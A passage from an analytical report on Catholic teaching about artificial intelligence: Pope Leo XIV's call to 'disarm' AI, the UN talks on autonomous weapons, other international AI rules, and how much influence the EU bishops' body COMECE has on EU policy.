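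Pope Leo XIV has objected to military spending as well as the weapons. The Catholic Herald reported that when he received COMECE's leaders soon after his election in May 2025, he was concerned that the money for Europe's growing military budgets could be "taken from social assistance".

### What the pope means by disarming AI

At the launch of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo said that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). He applies the term to more than weapons, writing in the encyclical that disarming AI means "preventing it from dominating humanity", not rejecting technology, as quoted in Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026). He also wants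 AI to be accessible to all and open to debate.

The call to disarm AI is modelled on nuclear disarmament, which the church has long supported, according to PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*. The comparison conveys the urgency but is less useful as a plan. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh enriched uranium, but the same chip can run a hospital's scanner or guide a missile. Governments would therefore have to disarm AI mainly through rules about its use, and compliance with those rules is much harder to verify.

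In the fifth chapter, on war, Leo cites the Holy See's observation that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, and holds that this conflicts with the rule that force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence, PPC Land reports. The reasoning is plausible, because a government that risks machines instead of conscripts loses fewer soldiers and faces less protest at home. But these machines also make it easier for a small country to resist an invasion, so the argument counts more against attackers than against defenders.

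He also writes that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation", and that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). This standard is demanding because it requires more than formal control, and a soldier who presses a button whenever a screen turns red is hardly exercising self-aware control.

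PPC Land calls the passage a direct prohibition of autonomous weapons, which slightly overstates it. Leo forbids people to delegate a decision to kill, and some autonomous weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, involve no such delegation. The hard case is a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds within ten square kilometres. The operator chooses the type of target, the place and the time, but the software selects the individual tanks, and therefore the crews who are killed.

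Some engineers defend autonomous weapons by arguing that software does not panic or take revenge, and might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Better accuracy would not answer Leo's objection that nobody has judged whether the person killed should die. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will find this objection hard to accept if the difference in accuracy is large. So far there is little public evidence of such a difference from real wars.

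The Holy See has made the same case at the UN for years. It is only an observer in the General Assembly, but it is a full party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. It has asked for a binding treaty on these weapons and a moratorium until there is one. Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

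### The case for European military AI

The strongest argument for these systems comes from the war in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio, and both armies jam the signal. If the link breaks in the last few hundred metres, an ordinary drone misses, but one with software on board can keep following the target the pilot chose. An army without such software would waste many of its drones.

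Another argument for military AI is defence against drones. About twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and NATO pilots shot some of them down with missiles that cost many times more than the drones. A raid by several hundred would overwhelm human gunners, so governments want software that can track them all and direct cheap interceptors. Small countries also have fewer soldiers. Estonia, with fewer than 1.4 million people, cannot field as many as Russia.

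A ban that Russia ignored would bind only the countries Russia might attack. Five EU members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) reasoned this way in 2025, when they gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The bishops cannot easily dismiss this argument, because Catholic teaching permits legitimate defence.

Governments also argue that people can stay responsible for what these weapons do. A commander can limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, and engineers can test the software and record what it did. Helsing says a human operator of its HX-2 drone stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. In military usage, a person in the loop approves each strike, and a person on the loop watches and can intervene.

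That "or" obscures a serious difficulty. The best reason to make a weapon autonomous is that the enemy may cut its link to the operator, but an operator who has lost the link cannot intervene. Human control then depends on choices made before launch. This works well enough when the target is a tank in an empty field, but it works badly when the target is a man with a rifle in a town, because he may be a soldier, a hunter or someone trying to surrender.

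Having a person approve each strike does not guarantee human control either. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, which would make their approval little more than a formality. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants.

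The Red Cross has proposed a compromise that would address much of both arguments. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others by type of target, place, duration and scale. Europe could keep its missile defences and drones that attack tanks, but it would give up some military advantage against infantry, which is a real loss for a country that expects to be outnumbered.

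### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments could start negotiating such limits in November 2026, at a CCW conference in Geneva. Support had been growing, and in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of an existing draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty. On 4 September 2026, an expert group led by a Dutch ambassador agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as a diplomat put it in a transcript from the United Nations (2026). This means the group had not agreed whether the instrument would be binding.

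On 22 October, Ireland and 49 other states, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's sessions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Britain did not join them. The United States preferred to leave controls to individual states under existing humanitarian law.

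The EU has attended these meetings since 1995 but has only observer status, although all 27 of its members are parties. *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted to let observers speak only in a slot at the end of each day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, called Russia's terms "a prospective veto" over what observers say.

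Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report on Chronicle.lu. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The Holy See has the same veto as Russia, but it can't use that veto to secure the agreement it wants.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. A proposed "protocol", which would have been a treaty, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions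 had been removed.

Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him, but the news agencies confirm the main point. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The 2028 deadline is some progress, but a state that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still refuse a treaty.

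Campaigners therefore want willing governments to write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No state could veto it, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out. The Holy See accepted a similar outcome when it became one of the first to ratify the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state and only a few EU members have joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would still govern what its members buy. EU governments could also act without a treaty by applying the Defence Fund's condition on human control to their own purchases.

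### Other international rules on AI

In his August 2026 speech, Leo said that oversight of AI can operate at local, national and international levels, and he quoted the encyclical's call for "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility" (Vatican). He does not expect governments to settle everything in one treaty. Outside the weapons talks, most international work on AI concerns civilian uses.

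| Process | Weapons | The EU's part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN weapons talks (CCW) | Yes | Observer; all 27 members are parties | None yet for autonomous weapons; the status of the planned instrument is open |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Outside their remit | Speaks for its members in the Dialogue | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | National defence excluded | Negotiated and signed it | Binding on parties that ratify it, once in force |
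| "Manchester Compact" | Not named in the British proposal | Member of the G20 | None yet |

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's forty experts assess the evidence on AI, and governments discuss policy in the Dialogue. The United States voted against the panel's appointment. The Holy See (2026) welcomed the panel at a meeting with its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It said that a rigorous assessment of risks is "an act of responsibility" and not an obstacle to progress, and that ethics must shape a system's design from the start. It did not raise weapons, which the panel is not allowed to study.

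The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Speaking for the EU and its member states, senior European Commission official Roberto Viola called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The EU wanted the talks to rest on independent science and to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technological advances at any cost, as EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports. Rights groups could point out that the EU was postponing its own high-risk duties in the same month.

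The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these texts written as a treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and its two Councils. The Holy See took part in the negotiations as an observer. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people ways to challenge serious decisions. The EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and intends to carry it out mainly through the AI Act. The convention takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

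In 2024, COMECE supported Pope Francis's call for a binding international agreement, AgenSIR reported. The convention differs somewhat from the treaty COMECE had in mind. It leaves each party some freedom in how it deals with private companies. It also excludes national defence and does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. The AI Act has much the same gap on defence and national security.

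Britain made the newest proposal. On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The EU is a member of the G20 in its own right, alongside France, Germany and Italy, so it can help write the text. G20 agreements are normally political commitments that no court can enforce.

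The compact's first aim is close to the bishops' demand that human agency remain paramount. Britain could gain from EU support, since the AI Act already contains detailed rules on oversight. In return, the EU could ask that the promise of human control extend to weapons. Britain might refuse, as it has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. France and Germany asked for a negotiating mandate in October, so they at least have reason to make the request.

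## Whether a church statement can influence EU policy

COMECE has no vote on the AI Act, the gigafactories or a treaty on autonomous weapons, so it has to persuade the people who do. It can reach them through the Article 17 dialogue, public consultations, private meetings with officials, and national bishops who know their own governments.

### How COMECE reaches lawmakers

The dialogue that Article 17 requires consists mostly of meetings. Once a year the European Commission invites religious leaders to a high-level meeting and holds a separate one for philosophical organisations. The European Parliament organises seminars, such as the one in June 2026 where Emmanuel Agius spoke about AI for COMECE. Between these events, COMECE seeks working meetings with the Commission official who coordinates the dialogue and with the staff of the commissioner in charge.

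In its annual report for 2025, COMECE describes the dialogue as a chance to "provide concrete input to EU policy and legislation", not to gain visibility. Some of the meetings fit that description. In March 2025 Antonella Sberna, the Parliament vice-president responsible for the dialogue, met religious representatives to choose topics in light of the Commission's planned legislation. That December, at a seminar on the EU's next long-term budget, COMECE's general secretary called the Commission's proposal "insufficient in volume and risky in several of its implications".

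The annual high-level meeting is less useful for AI policy because Magnus Brunner, the commissioner who runs the dialogue, is responsible for home affairs and migration, while Henna Virkkunen handles AI. Brunner can pass on a message about AI, but his staff do not draft AI law.

In November 2025 the bishops had two good opportunities to discuss AI. On 17 November, two days before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, COMECE's vice-president, Bishop Czeslaw Kozon, attended the high-level meeting, which was about polarisation. He asked for an EU coordinator against anti-Christian hatred. On 24 November a delegation of churches met a minister from Denmark, which then chaired the Council, and talked mainly about Ukraine and migration. AI does not appear in COMECE's short accounts of the two meetings, though someone may have raised it.

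Even participants in the dialogue find it stale. Brunner agreed in October 2025 that the high-level meetings risked becoming a formality. Stefan Lunte, who retired that December after thirty years as a COMECE adviser, said the relationship was entering "a phase of routine", like an old couple whose romance had faded. He suspected that officials had not always seen the value of talking to church leaders, and that bishops had not always found the best way to address officials.

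Consultations are open to everyone and do not depend on Article 17. COMECE replied to the White Paper on AI in 2020 and takes part in the Apply AI Alliance, a Commission forum on the use of AI. It has also applied to join the AI Act's advisory forum. A seat there would probably be more useful than another annual meeting because the forum's members advise on the Act itself. But EDRi complained that the Commission had made little use of the advisory forum when preparing the Omnibus.

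Private contacts are harder to trace. Lunte recalled that COMECE's main tools in its early years were "Meals and letters, in that order". He would invite an official to breakfast and write afterwards to clarify what they had discussed. In July 2025 COMECE helped the German bishop Heiner Wilmer meet Commission staff, and they discussed the ethical development of AI among other topics. That September it co-organised a conference in Parliament on AI and human trafficking. The host, Javier Zarzalejos, is a better contact for influencing AI law than the commissioner for migration, because he chairs the civil liberties committee, one of the two that later handled the AI part of the Omnibus.

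Lobbying national governments may be the most effective way to influence EU policy, since they vote in the Council. A bishop in Warsaw or Rome may know ministers whom an adviser in Brussels does not. The bishops of the G7 countries took this approach in their 2026 appeal, which the USCCB published. Three of those countries, France, Germany and Italy, belong to the EU. But COMECE cannot instruct a national conference to lobby, and none is known to have taken the October statement to its government.

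### The reception of the October statement

Almost all coverage of the statement was in the Catholic press. In Britain, ICN carried COMECE's release on 19 October, the day of publication. The Austrian agency Kathpress ran *EU-Bischofskommission* the same day, based on a report by the German Catholic agency KNA. A German church website and Darmoros in Poland covered the statement on 20 October, and Catholic Culture listed the principles without comment on 21 October. The Dutch church published *EU-bisschoppen* (Kruse, 2026) on its website on 30 October.

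The only general newspaper known to have covered the statement is Brazil's Gazeta do Povo, which reprinted a Catholic News Agency article on 20 October. Most of the coverage repeats COMECE's release or one of the two agency reports, neither of which quotes a legislator, a company or a critic.

No EU institution, political party or technology company appears to have replied publicly to the statement by early December 2026. This does not mean they rejected it. Officials seldom answer texts addressed to Europe in general, and the bishops' release made no request that a particular office could grant or refuse. Someone may also have thanked COMECE privately.

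The EU's response to *Magnifica humanitas* was very different. Camara reported that the Commission's spokesperson praised it the next day and again in June. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) also welcomed it. Its article *Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* calls the pope's message "strong and clear" and highlights his praise of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, which contains the melody of the EU's anthem. So officials were willing to comment on Catholic views of AI when the pope expressed them and the world's press was interested.

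COMECE has benefited from the pope's fame too. About 80 journalists registered for its press conference at the Vatican in May 2025, after Leo XIV first received its leaders, and COMECE calls this the largest press event in its history. Its press officer, Alessandro Di Maio, has pointed out that the EU has almost no media that cover the whole continent, so COMECE has to interest each country's newsrooms separately. National editors have little reason to print a short list of principles.

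### What became of COMECE's earlier requests

In 2020, COMECE asked the EU to coordinate the goals of AI, according to The Tablet. Four years later, the EU adopted a single law for all its members. The request appears to have been fully met, but that is little evidence of COMECE's influence if lawmakers already intended to pass such a law.

But Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation for a coordinated European approach to AI in July 2019, before she became president of the Commission. The White Paper COMECE was replying to had also warned against diverging national rules. COMECE therefore supported a plan that already existed. Its later praise of the Act is even weaker evidence of influence, because COMECE published it on 2 February 2024, the day the member states' ambassadors approved the final text.

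Other requests had mixed results. The first in the table comes from the 2024 statement by COMECE's ethics commission, and the others come from the annual report.

| Request | What happened | Sign of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the AI Liability Directive (2024) | The Commission announced its withdrawal a year later | None |
| Include faith-based groups in the Commission's Youth Advisory Board (June 2025) | The Commission did not include them, but the board's working methods matched several of COMECE's suggestions | Weak, because the board started a month later and its rules may already have been settled |
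| Fill the vacant post of special envoy for freedom of religion or belief (October 2025) | Mairead McGuinness held the post by October 2026 | Plausible, but the post had existed since 2016 and others also wanted it filled |
| Respect national health laws in any EU scheme to fund abortion care (December 2025) | Parliament voted for the citizens' initiative that demanded such a scheme | None in Parliament |

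The vacant envoy post is the most promising case for church influence. The bishops wrote directly to von der Leyen about this single post, which the Commission could fill without new legislation. The October statement, by contrast, asks the EU and twenty-seven governments to implement eight broad principles.

COMECE also credits its talks with the Commission for "tangible improvements" to the high-level meeting of 2025. The Commission restored press coverage, added an informal conversation with Brunner beforehand and prepared questions to guide the discussion. These changes, which concern only the dialogue itself, are among its best-documented effects.

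Research on lobbying suggests that this is typical. The political scientist François Foret drew on a survey of members of the European Parliament for *Religion and Politics in the European Union* (2015). He found that religion seldom determined what members did, and that churches mostly had to follow the same rules as other interest groups.

The churches' best-known campaign in Brussels fits his account, since they had more success in gaining a hearing than in changing how the EU described itself. In the early 2000s they wanted the preamble of the planned European constitution to mention God or Christianity, and Pope John Paul II publicly supported them. Governments agreed only to a phrase about Europe's "cultural, religious and humanist inheritance", but the churches did obtain the article on dialogue that later became Article 17.

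Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) compared the positions of nearly 2,700 interest groups on 56 Commission proposals with the eventual outcomes. It found that a group's success depended heavily on the combined strength of everyone on its side of the issue, so a small organisation can succeed when it has strong allies. COMECE had many allies in opposing legal personality for robots, which may be why the outcome looks like a victory for the bishops. EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC would have been natural partners on the Omnibus, but COMECE does not appear to have joined their campaigns.

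### The secularist objection

Secularists object to the churches' access whether or not it produces results. The European Humanist Federation, which represented humanist associations in Brussels until it merged into Humanists International, argued that churches should take part in public debate like any other group, without privileged access to EU institutions. Catholics for a Free Choice, an American group that disagrees with the bishops on abortion, also criticized this privilege in the title of its 2003 report on the Vatican and the EU, *Preserving Power and Privilege*. The group also denies that bishops speak for all Catholics.

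The critics are right that bishops do not represent everyone. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about 41% of people in the EU described themselves as Catholic, and Catholics do not elect their bishops. But COMECE claims only to convey the bishops' views, and officials should read its statements that way. Bishops and lay Catholics probably disagree much more about abortion than about biased hiring software.

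Defenders of the dialogue reply that Article 17 gives philosophical organisations the same entitlement, and secularists have used it. The Commission refused to hold a seminar that the European Humanist Federation had proposed on conflicts between religious freedom and other rights. The federation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. In 2013 the Ombudsman criticised the refusal and called on the Commission to clarify its rules. The Commission published guidelines on the dialogue later that year. The two sides still do not have equal weight, because the Catholic Church has bishops in every member state, while humanist associations have few staff and are much less well known.

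Defenders also say that churches bring views that companies do not. Without churches, unions and charities, officials would hear even more from companies with products to sell. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year lobbying the EU. COMECE's entire budget, which also covers migration, farming and many other issues, is less than 1% of that.

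The church has interests of its own. It employs people, runs schools and hospitals, and keeps records on millions of members. According to COMECE, the bishops discussed the church's data processing with the EU's ambassador to the Holy See in March 2025. Bishops who speak about data protection rules are therefore speaking partly for an organisation that has to follow them.

The defenders make a good case for listening to churches, but the secularists have the better argument about whether churches should have a separate channel. Consumer groups and disability charities also bring views that companies lack, and they rely on the general dialogue with civil society. The separate channel seems to do little practical harm in AI policy, since there is no sign that Article 17 gave the bishops any influence over the text of the AI Act.

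### Whether principles this general commit anyone

Even people who have no objection to the churches may think the statement is too vague to matter, because a company could endorse all eight principles without changing the software it sells.

Research on ethical codes gives this objection considerable support. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers what they would do in eleven ethically difficult situations at work. The researchers first showed some participants the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, and told them to consider it. These participants' decisions did not differ measurably from those of the others. The experiment measured survey answers rather than conduct over a career, but it suggests that simply reading principles is unlikely to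 change behaviour.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt contrasted AI development with medicine. Medical ethics also starts from broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long experience of applying their principles and can lose their licence for breaking them. Software developers mostly work for an employer's commercial aims, and no licensing body can stop them from practising.

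The Vatican's Rome Call shows how hard it is to prove that a church statement had an effect. According to Catholic News Agency, it recommended that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. The AI Act now requires this, but an expert group appointed by the Commission had already recommended it in April 2019. Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call in February 2020, and both restricted their sales of facial recognition technology that June. The protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which were taking place at the time, are a much more likely cause.

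Principles can still influence lawmakers. The AI Act's preamble refers to the seven principles in the expert group's 2019 guidelines, and its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, complained at the time that industry had weakened the guidelines by removing "red lines", including one on social scoring. Two years later, the Commission proposed to ban social scoring. However, the Commission had asked for the guidelines and EU governments had helped to write the OECD's text, whereas COMECE offered its principles uninvited.

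The objection is therefore right about the statement alone, but COMECE could still base specific requests on it. Its advisers know how to argue from law, and on abortion funding COMECE relied on the treaty rule that leaves health policy to the member states. In the negotiations on the Cloud and AI Development Act, COMECE could cite care for creation and ask that every data centre given a faster permit publish its water use. It could also cite the third principle and ask the Commission to use its 2027 digital package to restore the explanations that companies no longer have to enter in the public register. Officials would have to accept or refuse such requests, and anyone could check the result.
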